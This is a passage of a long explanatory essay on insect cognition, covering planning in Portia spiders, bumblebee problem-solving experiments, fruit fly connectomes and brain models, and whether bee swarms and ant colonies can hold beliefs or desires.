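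Researchers could test how much of a route *Portia* plans by putting a fork halfway along the correct walkway, where the spider can't see the prey. A spider that had stored only the starting point would have to guess at the fork, unless it remembered the prey's position and took the branch that led more directly towards it. To rule this out, researchers would need to make the correct branch lead away from the prey at first. They could also leave a gap small enough for the spider to jump. A spider following the scanning rule would turn its gaze back at this gap as at any other, but one that was planning its actions along the route should accept the gap.

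*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* uses *Portia* to argue that researchers should start from what they would expect given what they already know about the animal, rather than automatically from the simplest explanation. *Portia* has excellent vision and hunts prey that behave in many different ways. For example, it waits until one kind of web-building spider is busy wrapping an insect before crossing the web to attack. These abilities are a good reason to take planning seriously, but a spider that often makes detours might equally well have evolved a good rule for looking at them.

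Carruthers holds that beliefs and desires must interact in making simple plans, but he doesn't say that a plan must cover every step. A spider would meet this requirement if it headed for the foot of a walkway because the walkway leads to prey. If the scanning rule fully explains the spider's choice, it heads there only because it has looked there most, and its interest in the prey affects the choice only by controlling where it looks.

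### What bees learn in steps, and by watching

Chained learning explains some of the cleverest-looking bumblebee behavior. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, experimenters taught bees to pull a string to get an artificial flower out from under a transparent table. They began with half-covered flowers, then covered three quarters of each, so that the bees had to slide it out with their legs. At each stage, the bees got a reward for making a small change to what they were already doing.

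Trained bees prefer strings attached to a flower over strings with a break in them, but this may not mean that they understand what the string does. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks* found that bees have this preference only after they have pulled strings, and that they choose by matching what they see to a remembered image.

In 2017, Olli Loukola and three colleagues gave bumblebees a task in which they had to move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar solution. Some first watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, because the two nearer ones had been stuck down during its training. When the observers got their turn, all three balls were loose, and the bees usually moved the nearest one. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, the bees also used a ball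 of a different colour from the one they knew.

The observers clearly weren't copying the demonstrator's exact movements. But they already knew that a ball in the centre meant sugar, and watching may have taught them only that balls move. A bee that looked for sugar in the centre and then grabbed the first ball it met would usually take the nearest one. The observers' method was more efficient than the demonstrator's, but they could have arrived at it without comparing the two.

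In *Prior associations affect bumblebees’ generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022) taught bees to choose a ball that matched the colour of a goal. The bees learned this, but how well they generalised in a later test depended on which colours they had seen in training.

Bees have more trouble when the first step brings no reward. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that some bees had opened puzzle boxes, pulled strings and rolled balls without a demonstrator. The researchers therefore built a box that needed two steps, with sugar only after the second. No bee learned to open it alone. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step too. A third of the bees that watched those demonstrators learned the whole sequence.

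### A flower on the ceiling

In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and four colleagues reported in *Science* that bumblebees could solve a problem of this kind without first seeing it demonstrated. They based their test on an experiment from more than a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to get a banana that Wolfgang Köhler had hung out of reach.

Instead of a banana, the bee had to reach a blue ring that it had learned to associate with sugar. The ring was on the ceiling of a round chamber about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high, according to Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*. The ceiling was too low for the bee to fly and too high for it to reach the ring from the floor. The floor had four pits, one of them under the ring, and the chamber held a foam ball that fitted into them. The bee could reach the ring by rolling the ball into the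 pit under it and climbing on top.

The paper's dataset, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), describes three experiments, the second of which had two versions.

| Experiment | Set-up | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bee can see the flower; three groups have had different pre-training | Whether bees can solve the problem, and what they need to know first |
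| 2a | A barrier hides the flower from the place where the ball starts | Whether a bee must see the flower while it starts moving the ball |
| 2b | The ball has to go through several compartments; for some bees there is no flower | Whether bees would move the ball that far anyway |
| 3 | There are two hidden compartments, and the bee has seen which one contains the flower | Whether a bee takes the ball to the side it remembers |

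In the first experiment, one group of bees learned that the flower contained sugar and became familiar with the ball. In other sessions, the ball covered the flower and these bees had to push it off to drink. A second group learned about the flower but never encountered the ball, and a third encountered neither. Each bee was then tested once, for up to 15 minutes. About three quarters of the first group solved the problem. Prisco reports that no bee in the other two groups did.

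The barriers matter because a bee that could see the flower might not need a plan. If each push brought the ball closer to something blue, that sight might encourage the bee to keep pushing in the same direction. Some larger-brained animals rely on this sort of feedback. When experimenters restricted what New Caledonian crows could see in a string-pulling task, none of the crows showed a significant preference for the connected string. But when a barrier hid the flower from a new group of bees, about 80% still moved the ball through a small opening and under the flower, according to NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps*.

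### How many chose the right side?

The third experiment tests most directly whether bees remember where the ball needs to go. A bee choosing between the two compartments at random would be right half the time, so the strength of the evidence depends on the exact number of correct choices.

Two articles report that 16 of 22 bees succeeded, but they seem to describe different experiments. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* gives this count for the chamber with a wall and a small opening, while Kovac (2026), in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, gives it for rolling the ball into the right pit. The dataset's description lists whether each bee succeeded in the third experiment but doesn't give a total.

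If 16 of 22 is the right count for the two compartments, bees choosing at random would do at least that well about 2.6% of the time (110,056 of 4,194,304 equally likely outcomes). A two-sided test, which also counts results equally far from chance in the wrong direction, gives 5.2%. That just misses the usual 5% threshold, so the result would be only suggestive on its own. The biologist Nichola Raihani, in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, writes that the bees overwhelmingly took the ball to the flower's side, which sounds stronger than 16 of 22.

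The same calculation wouldn't work for the four pits, because a bee has 15 minutes and can push the ball from one pit to another, so it could reach the correct pit by chance in more than one try. Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* provides more useful evidence, reporting that most of the successful bees rolled the ball to the right place without trying the wrong ones first.

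### Were the bees untrained?

In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". This seems to conflict with the pre-training, in which the bees got sugar by pushing the ball off the flower. It is more accurate to say that nobody trained them to roll the ball *under* the flower or to climb on it.

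Raihani thinks this earlier experience was critical. The bees that had never moved a ball to get food didn't solve the problem, so she suspects the others had learned that moving the ball brings food and couldn't have reasoned their way to the solution without that experience.

The control groups can't settle this, because the bees that had no reward for moving the ball had also never seen the ball. They may have failed only because they were afraid of it. Loukola himself told Prisco that bees need to lose their fear of new objects before they can solve the problem. The study lacks a control group that knows the flower and has spent time with the ball but has never got sugar by moving it. If those bees succeeded as often as the others, Raihani's explanation would be wrong.

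Even if she is right, the training would explain only part of what the bees did. They had learned to push the ball away from the flower, but in the test they had to bring it to the flower. A bee that just repeated the rewarded movement would have no reason to prefer the correct pit.

An experiment with pigeons gives some idea of how much training a full chain needs. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach, the birds pushed the box under it, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned to push the box, but not towards a target, didn't solve the problem. The successful pigeons had practised each part of the solution. The bees had practised much less of it, so their success is harder to explain by chained learning.

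### Play that happened to pay

Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, so some bees might have moved the ball for fun and climbed on it when it happened to stop under the flower. Loukola accepts that this could explain the first experiment. This is one reason the bees without a flower in the second experiment are important. If they took the ball to the last compartment nearly as often as the bees with a flower, the flower would have little effect on where the bees took it.

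According to Courthouse News, some bees rolled the ball when there was no reward, which suggests that immediate reward wasn't the only thing driving them. The behavior is equally consistent with play. But play alone can't explain why bees would take the ball to the correct one of two compartments, which requires them at least to remember where the flower is.

A bee could remember this without using the ball as a means of reaching the flower. It might want to go to the flower and also like rolling balls. If it keeps hold of the ball on the way, the ball will end up in the right place. The bee then needs no plan to climb onto the ball, since climbing takes it closer to something blue that it already wants to reach. This explanation also fits the hidden-flower experiments, because the bees could look into the compartments before they moved the ball, and the dataset records which compartment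 each bee checked last.

This explanation requires more coincidence than planning does, because the bee has to take the ball through a narrow opening for no reason connected with the flower. Experimenters could easily test it by giving trained bees the same hidden compartments but putting the flower on the floor, where they could drink without help. The bees should leave the ball behind if they had been using it to gain height, but bring it as often as before if they just liked having it with them.

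Bhambore told Kovac about a few bees, not reported in the paper, that found another way to the flower. They hung from the ceiling and tried to drink without using the ball. The experimenters couldn't count this as a success, but we would expect it of a bee that wanted the sugar and wasn't just repeating what it had done with the ball. Bees often cling to things upside down, though, so this may not have taken much thought.

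Researchers often call a solution like this insight, meaning the animal suddenly sees how to solve the problem. Ece Nur Akmeşe, one of Bhambore's co-authors, says a bee can seem to explore aimlessly one moment and go straight to the solution the next. The team hopes to look for signs of insight in slow-motion video. But a bee could act on beliefs and desires without a sudden realisation, and a sudden change in its behaviour wouldn't show that it understood why the ball helped.

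To find out whether bees understand that, the team wants to test whether they can tell a useful object from a useless one. For example, experimenters could offer a ball and a flat disc that is just as easy to move but too low to help a bee reach the flower. The bees would need equal experience of moving both objects, with equal rewards, before the flower was moved to the ceiling. If they then took the ball rather than the disc to the flower on their first attempt, neither past rewards nor a liking for rolling things would easily explain the choice.

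## Does a complete wiring diagram make belief talk unnecessary?

Most of the evidence about what insects believe or want comes from watching what they do. Researchers can now also trace the connections between a fly's neurons, from its eyes to its legs. If they could eventually explain every movement this way, appealing to beliefs and desires might seem unnecessary.

### What researchers have mapped

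A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Until 2023, biologists had complete connectomes only for animals with at most a few hundred brain neurons, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) then mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, which can already learn and choose between actions. Dorkenwald and colleagues followed with the FlyWire map of an adult female fruit fly's brain.

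Two newer maps also include the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a female's nervous system, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes a male's. The male's synapse count comes from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

| Fruit fly map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
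|---|---|---|---|
| Larval brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult female brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Adult female brain and nerve cord | 2026 | About 160,000 | On the order of 100 million |
| Adult male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 125 million |

The synapse counts aren't directly comparable. For the FlyWire map, software detected about 130 million synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues could link only 54.5 million of them to an identified neuron on both sides. They found nearly all connections of ten or more synapses but missed some weaker ones.

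The maps already give some idea of where a fly's goals might come from. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), males and females have largely the same sensory and motor neurons. The neurons that differ are mostly in between, in regions involved in making decisions, and make up just under 5% of the male's brain. The two sexes can therefore respond differently to the same signals. We would expect this if they had the same information but different goals, but it could also happen if each sex had its own innate links between a smell and a response.

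*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* estimates how strongly each neuron can influence every other one. Sensory neurons in a body part generally have the strongest influence on the neurons that drive that part. The central complex and most of the mushroom body have comparatively little influence on those driving neurons. The paper compares this arrangement to Rodney Brooks' layered robots, in which many actions don't need the higher layers. If a fly has beliefs and desires, they probably adjust behaviour that mostly runs without them, which fits Carruthers' two-route architecture.

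### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly one affects another. Researchers usually estimate strength by counting synapses, which can mislead them because in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse has ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. The fly maps leave out electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. They also don't show the effects of neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can act on neurons far from where they are released. Muscles are missing too, although researchers have worked out which muscles many of the motor neurons control.

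The wiring diagram may not show what a fly has learned either. Learning about a smell weakens existing connections, so two flies that have learned opposite things about it could have diagrams that look the same.

Researchers can disagree about how signals spread even when they use the same wiring diagram. Some have found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which suggests that activity could easily spread throughout it. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models how activity would change over time, and finds small circuits that have little effect on one another. To find out which is right, experimenters will have to stimulate neurons in living flies and see which others respond.

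### A model of feeding and grooming

Even so, the wiring is enough to predict a lot. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons built from the FlyWire map. Each simulated neuron has a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and fires if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, and the effect then fades.

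Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number to make the model work, the effect of a single synapse. With the value they chose, a single signal would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Usually, a neuron fires only when several signals arrive close together in time.

When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. So the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

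They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. Of the 11 types the model picked out, 10 did so when the team activated them with light in real flies, as did 4 of the other 95. The model's predictions were therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92.

More impressively, the model predicted that another group of taste neurons would suppress feeding movements, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. Activating them in real flies suppressed the response to weak sugar solution but not to strong solution, and the model had predicted this difference too.

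The model also identified the main neurons already known to make a fly groom its antennae. It predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a key cell in this circuit and that another group would not, even though both connect to it directly. Recordings from flies confirmed this prediction.

The team could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% of them were correct. Excluding the 106 about proboscis extension, 84% were correct. The model failed on Usnea, a type of neuron that flies need for feeding. Usnea probably works by releasing neuropeptides, which the simulation leaves out.

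The simulation also leaves out the fly's internal state, so the simulated fly is never hungry or full. In a real fly, hunger mainly changes the responses of the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. The model's success can't show that a fly's desire for food explains nothing, because the model includes nothing that could count as such a desire. Extending the proboscis to sugar is also close to a reflex, and even those who think insects have beliefs wouldn't explain it by citing a belief.

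### A model of vision

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the circuits a fly uses to see movement as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The wiring left 734 values unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, so the researchers set them by training the network to estimate motion in video clips. They did this 50 times, producing 50 versions with the same wiring but different values.

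They compared the ten versions that did best at this task with the results of 26 earlier studies. Taken together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or to light getting darker. The best version predicted 30 of them correctly.

The wiring alone did not predict everything. When the team kept the correct wiring but chose the unknown values at random, the network still predicted responses to light and dark well, but it predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Even the trained versions sometimes differed from one another. In real flies, neurons of a type called T4c respond to upward motion, but in the model they responded most to upward motion in some versions, to downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The versions that matched real flies also did slightly better at the task on average.

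So to predict what these neurons respond to, the team had to know what the circuit does as well as how it is connected. This shows that a wiring diagram can leave open what a neuron's activity stands for, though it doesn't mean that the neurons have beliefs about motion.

### The argument from complete knowledge

Suppose researchers filled in everything the connectome leaves out and could trace each of a fly's movements back through its neurons. Someone might then argue that the neurons fully explain why the fly turned towards some vinegar, and that we should stop talking about a desire for vinegar because it would add nothing to the explanation.

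Paul Churchland took a similar argument much further in 1981. He thought neuroscience might show that even people have no beliefs or desires, much as chemistry showed that there is no phlogiston, a substance that burning things were once thought to give off.

But discovering a mechanism sometimes gives us more reason to believe in the thing it explains. Biologists inferred from patterns of inheritance that genes existed, long before they knew what genes were made of. They kept talking about genes after they discovered that genes are made of DNA. The argument about the fly assumes that a desire must be something in addition to the fly's neurons. If the desire is a state of those neurons, explaining the turn by the neurons doesn't leave the desire out.

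Dennett gives a different kind of reply in "Real Patterns" (1991), using the Game of Life, a computer program with a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can tell at once that an undisturbed glider will be 100 squares away after 400 steps. Gliders appear nowhere in the rules, and applying the rules to every square gives the same answer with far more work.

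Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. Belief and desire could be such patterns in an animal's behaviour, and a complete account of its neurons wouldn't make them less real. This is a good answer to the claim that only neurons explain anything. But Dennett's test counts any pattern that helps us predict as real, including those in a thermostat's behaviour, so we can't use it to determine whether a fly has separate states for what it believes and what it wants.

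The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a stricter account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He thinks a state inside an animal represents something if its relation to that thing helps explain how the animal succeeds at tasks that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform. A simple example is an ant's home vector, which gets the ant home because it corresponds to the nest's position.

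On Shea's account, finding the cells that carry a representation supports the claim that it exists. But researchers might also find that nothing carries it. For example, inspecting the design of Herbert, the can-collecting robot, could show that no part of it represented a can on the desk. Shea's account covers representations in general, though, so a state can meet his conditions without being a belief.

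People also have neurons that produce their movements. If a complete account of a fly's neurons showed that it has no desires, a complete account of a person's would show that she didn't go to the fridge because she wanted a beer. Churchland might accept this, but most people would think something is wrong with the argument. They would still need positive evidence that flies have desires, because people's minds could differ from flies' in many ways.

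### Taking the word "goal" out of a circuit

We can test these replies on the circuit that steers a walking fly. One patch of activity in this circuit corresponds to the fly's heading, and another, in the FC2 cells, corresponds to what researchers call its goal. Even *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which emphasises local control, says the central complex compares the fly's heading with its "internal goal".

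Without that word, we could say that the fly turns one way or the other, depending on the positions of the two patches, until those positions match. If we also knew how strongly all the cells affected one another, we could predict every turn.

This description would leave out why turning that way is usually useful to the fly. In the vinegar experiment, flies that followed the direction signalled by the FC2 cells normally got back to the smell, but they could not once the experimenters had removed the plume. To explain both outcomes, we have to mention how the signal relates to something outside the fly, as Shea requires.

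We would also miss what different cases have in common. The FC2 patch can mark the way back to vinegar or an arbitrary course the fly is holding. In both cases the fly turns until its heading matches the marked direction, which is the kind of pattern Dennett has in mind.

However, this account would still hold if we replaced "goal" with "set heading", the term we might use for a ship's autopilot. We need a name for what the FC2 cells do, but it needn't suggest that the fly wants anything.

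Another circuit that Dorkenwald and colleagues traced doesn't need a set heading. A fly has three small, simple eyes on top of its head. On each side of the brain, certain neurons receive inhibition from the simple eye on that side and a closely matched amount of excitation from the one on the other side, so they should respond to the difference in light between the two sides. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that this makes the fly roll until its simple eyes face the light. They compare the circuit to a Braitenberg vehicle, an imaginary machine that steers towards light because its sensors are wired directly to its motors.

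No separate part of this circuit specifies which way the fly should face, and someone would have to rewire the circuit to make the fly face away from the light. In the steering circuit, by contrast, experimenters changed the fly's course just by activating different FC2 cells. Dennett might still allow us to say that the first circuit's goal is to face the light, if that helped us predict the fly's movements.

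To show that the fly has a desire, researchers would need to find out what moves the FC2 patch. Suppose a fly had learned that sugar lay in one direction and water in another. If the patch pointed to the sugar when the fly was hungry and to the water when it was thirsty, the fly's needs and what it had learned would together be setting its course. This could happen through the mushroom body, which receives signals about hunger and thirst and has connections to the fan-shaped body, where the FC2 cells are.

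### Comparing the brains of different insects

All the insect connectomes in the table come from one species, the fruit fly, which has no nest to return to. In November 2026 Lars Chittka and the neurobiologist Stanley Heinze called on researchers to compare connectomes across insects. Such comparisons could help show which circuits bees and ants need for the abilities that make them better candidates for having beliefs.

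Mapping the whole brain of every species would take a lot of resources. The 2026 thesis *Building a connectome of the insect brain's navigational center* presents a method that takes fewer, mapping the whole central complex coarsely and its key parts in detail. Researchers have used this approach to reconstruct the heading cells of six species. The cells were very similar in type, number and layout, though the circuits differed in some ways.

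If insects share much the same compass, the more important differences may be in how they store places and choose between them. For example, a connectome could help test Carruthers' claim that bees don't have a separate module for each kind of behaviour. If signals about the need for nectar, pollen and water all reached the same store of remembered places, a bee would have the connections that his account requires. If each need had its own store and path to the steering cells, the bee would look more like a collection of separate routines. Researchers could then check whether insects that don't return to known places lack the shared store.

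Researchers comparing species would need more than one brain from each, however. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the FlyWire map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Strong connections were largely the same in both, but connection strengths varied a surprising amount. The most common type of cell in the mushroom body was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. The Transmitter's *Cross-species connectome comparison shows uneven olfactory circuit evolution in flies* adds that the insects should ideally be the same age and weight and behave similarly.

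Even a clear difference between species wouldn't show what the cells represent, since Lappalainen and colleagues' models had the same wiring but were sometimes tuned to opposite directions of motion. If researchers found what looked like a shared store in a bee, they would still have to record from it while changing what the colony needed. The same memory of a place should then affect the bee's course more when the colony was short of the food there than when it wasn't.

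## Can a colony believe or want something?

A honeybee colony can choose a place to live and move there, although no single bee makes the choice. If beliefs and desires are defined by what they do, it shouldn't matter in principle whether they are states of a network of neurons or of a group of insects. Anyone who thinks a bee has beliefs because of how its brain is organised therefore has to ask whether a colony could be organised in the same way.

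### How a swarm finds a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honey bee colony divides. The queen leaves with up to 10,000 workers, which cluster on a branch while several hundred scouts look for a cavity to nest in. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (American Scientist, 2006) explains how they choose one.

A scout that finds a good cavity inspects it, returns to the cluster and dances to show its location, as a forager does for food. The scout dances more circuits for a better cavity. It then goes back for another look and dances again, with about 15 fewer circuits each time, until it stops.

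Suppose scouts from an excellent site A start with 90 circuits and scouts from a mediocre site B start with 30. Before it stops, each scout from A will dance 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and each scout from B will dance 30 + 15 = 45. The fading turns a threefold difference into a sevenfold one. The extra dancing also sends more scouts to inspect A, and many of them then dance for it too.

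The swarm starts preparing to leave when about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, which means that about 150 are visiting it overall, even if the dancers don't all agree yet. These scouts return to the cluster and press against other bees while making a high-pitched sound, which stimulates those bees to warm up their flight muscles. To test whether the number of scouts at one site matters, researchers put five identical nest boxes close together so the scouts would spread out among them. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box.

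Swarms usually choose good nest sites. When researchers offered several swarms four boxes of 15 litres and one of 40 litres, nearly all chose the large one, although scouts never found it first. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (2008), List, Elsholtz and Seeley explain this with a simulation of 200 scouts and five sites. They start from an old result about juries. If 101 jurors each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Scouts rely on dances to decide where to look, but each one judges the cavity for itself. If they danced for sites they hadn't inspected, one scout's mistake could spread through the swarm.

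### Silencing the other side

Fading dances may not be enough to settle the choice when two sites are equally good. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) found that scouts also interrupt one another. A scout butts its head against a dancer and makes a brief vibration called a stop signal. Dancers usually ignore a single signal but tend to stop after several.

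The team gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice of two identical nest boxes on an island with no natural cavities. They marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow paint at the other. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the swarms had chosen, dancers received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, so scouts were no longer mainly targeting dancers from the other box. Nobody knows how scouts had recognised those dancers, though they may have used the direction of the dance or the smell of the box.

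Both sides send stop signals, so it isn't obvious why the signals should break a tie. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives equations for how the number of scouts committed to each site changes. A simplified example has 100 scouts and two equally good sites. In each period, a fifth of the committed scouts give up, and dancers recruit more scouts when more are uncommitted. The right-hand column shows the same swarm after stop signals have made 10 scouts on each side give up.

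| | Before stop signals | After stop signals |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts for A, for B and uncommitted | 40, 30, 30 | 30, 20, 50 |
| A gains and loses | 6 and 8 | 7.5 and 6 |
| B gains and loses | 4.5 and 6 | 5 and 4 |
| A's lead in the next period | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Stop signals remove the same number of scouts from each side, but the larger side recruits more of them back. In this example, A's lead grows when more than 40 scouts are uncommitted and shrinks when fewer are. Seeley and colleagues' model has a similar threshold. The swarm stays split between equal sites if there are too few stop signals, and settles on one at random if there are enough.

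### A swarm as a set of neurons

In 2009 James Marshall and colleagues compared swarms with a model of decisions in the brain by Marius Usher and James McClelland. Suppose a monkey has to decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the model, one population of neurons collects evidence for "left" and another for "right", and whichever reaches a threshold first determines the answer. The activity of each population leaks away at a rate *k*, and each population inhibits the other with strength *w*. Leaving out random noise, the equations are:

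change in L = evidence for left − *k*L − *w*R

change in R = evidence for right − *k*R − *w*L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

change in (L − R) = (evidence for left − evidence for right) − (*k* − *w*)(L − R)

If *k* and *w* are equal, the last term disappears, and the brain adds up the difference in evidence. For a choice between two options, no other method reaches the same accuracy in less time on average.

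| In the brain model | In the swarm |
|---|---|
| A population of neurons for each answer | The scouts committed to each site |
| Noisy evidence from the senses | Scouts' inspections |
| Leaking activity | Dances that fade and scouts that give up |
| Inhibition between populations | Stop signals |
| Threshold | Enough scouts at one site |

Marshall and colleagues showed that a swarm could also choose optimally if scouts persuaded one another to switch directly from one site to the other. But Seeley and colleagues found that such a swarm would get stuck between two equal sites if commitment faded even slightly. Stop signals avoid this problem and match what the bees do, so the likeness still holds, but through a different mechanism from the one first proposed.

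A swarm may therefore choose in much the same way as a circuit in a monkey's brain. But few people think this circuit has its own beliefs and desires. It helps the monkey form a belief about the dots, and the monkey's desires depend mostly on other parts of its brain.

### Ants that choose better together

Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also choose nests collectively. A scout that accepts a nest leads others to it one at a time. When enough ants have gathered there, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony.

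Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether colonies choose more consistently than single ants. They used two nests, A and B, whose good and bad points roughly balanced. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the 26 colonies divided about equally between them. The experimenters then added a decoy, such as a nest like B but with a brighter interior, which these ants dislike. A decoy that is clearly worse than B shouldn't affect the choice between A and B, but it can make B look better by comparison. Adding a decoy changed the preferences of ants tested alone but not those of whole colonies.

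In a later experiment, the two researchers offered colonies and single ants either two nests or eight, half of them unsuitable. Inside Science reports that colonies picked suitable nests 90% of the time in both cases. Single ants did well with two nests, but with eight they were right only half the time, no better than chance, according to Science News. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight, so none had to keep track of many options.

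Colonies don't always choose better than single ants. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports that when one nest was much darker than the other, single ants chose correctly about 90% of the time and colonies about 80%. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that a group whose members recruit one another can also change its preferences when the number of options changes, because the best strength of recruitment depends on that number.

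The timing of ants' choices also limits the comparison with neurons. A brain that adds up differences in evidence should take longer when two options are similar. Single ants do take longer, but *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites evidence that colonies take less time when the nests are similar.

Sasaki and Pratt's results show that a colony's preferences aren't just its members' preferences on a larger scale, since the decoy changed individual ants' preferences but not the colony's. However, a colony could choose consistently without having beliefs. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, showed that a colony can compare nests even if each ant decides only whether to accept the nest it is in or keep searching. If 80% of ants accept a good nest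 and 30% accept a mediocre one, the good nest will usually fill up first.

### Can a colony be wrong?

The number of scouts committed to a site normally corresponds to how good the site is, and the swarm uses that number to decide when to leave. If more scouts gathered at a damp, cramped cavity than at a better one nearby, the swarm would be wrong about which was better.

The swarm can make a mistake that no bee in it has made. In the experiment with five boxes close together, the scouts weren't wrong about the boxes, but the swarm responded as if the place had less support than it did. *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* (2019) makes a similar point about illusions. When a person falls for an illusion, it makes no sense to say that one of her neurons was fooled, and a colony could likewise fall for one without any worker being fooled.

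Colonies can also correct their mistakes, and to a greater extent than a desert ant's home vector allows. Support for a site fades unless scouts keep visiting it and dancing for it. In a hive, bees that have been attacked at a feeding place discourage dancers from advertising it by giving them stop signals. *Hive Minded* found that stop signals also reduced dancing when food quality fell, and that the bees giving them probably didn't know about the change themselves.

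### Does a colony have separate information and goals?

A desire is much harder to find in a swarm. The number of scouts at a site reflects both what the cavity is like and how well it suits bees, because each scout has already combined the two in its dance. The only thing the swarm can then do with the result is move. So the number of scouts is more like one of Millikan's signals that both describe and direct than like a belief that works with a separate desire.

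According to *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, when two sites are equally good, the strength of stop signalling can determine how good they must be before a swarm settles on one. This could let a swarm wait for a better site, but a standard for accepting a site is not a separate goal.

Some ant colonies respond differently to their surroundings depending on their size. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, found that colonies leave the nest when the ground gets too warm, and that larger colonies leave at higher temperatures. This doesn't show that colonies have desires, because a colony's size is not a desire and the response could be a reflex whose threshold varies with size.

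Rock ants provide better evidence that a colony's information and goals are separate. In 2007 Nigel Franks and colleagues let colonies that already had a good nest explore a poor one for a week. They then destroyed the good nest and offered the colonies a choice between the familiar poor nest and an identical new one. The colonies preferred the new one, so they had learned something about the familiar nest when they had no need to move, and used it when they did. Their memory needed to contain only something like "avoid this nest". The preference disappeared when the experimenters removed any scent marks or turned the landmarks around, so part of that memory may have been on the ground rather than in the ants.

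A foraging honeybee colony also has changing needs. Some foragers remember where to find nectar, and others remember where to find pollen or water. When the hive is too hot, bees inside take water from returning collectors more quickly, which makes the collectors more likely to keep working and to dance. So the colony has information about several places, and its current need affects which ones its bees visit.

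This is close to what Carruthers requires of a single bee. But the colony mostly switches between groups of foragers, each with its own memories, rather than using one memory for several purposes. The colony looks more like a set of separate modules, which Carruthers thinks individual bees don't have.

### What a group agent needs

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups such as companies and courts can literally be agents. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent as a system with states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. The members needn't share an intention, so a swarm could qualify even though no scout is trying to make it agree. A crowd of shoppers doesn't qualify, because nothing organises their information and goals into a single course of action.

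A swarm could meet this definition. The scouts' support for each site represents the options, the bees' housing preferences motivate the swarm, and the swarm acts by flying. But List admits that even a thermostat might qualify, and says that calling it an agent adds little when a simpler mechanical explanation is available. A sceptic could say the same about the swarm, whose "belief" that site A is best is only a count of scouts.

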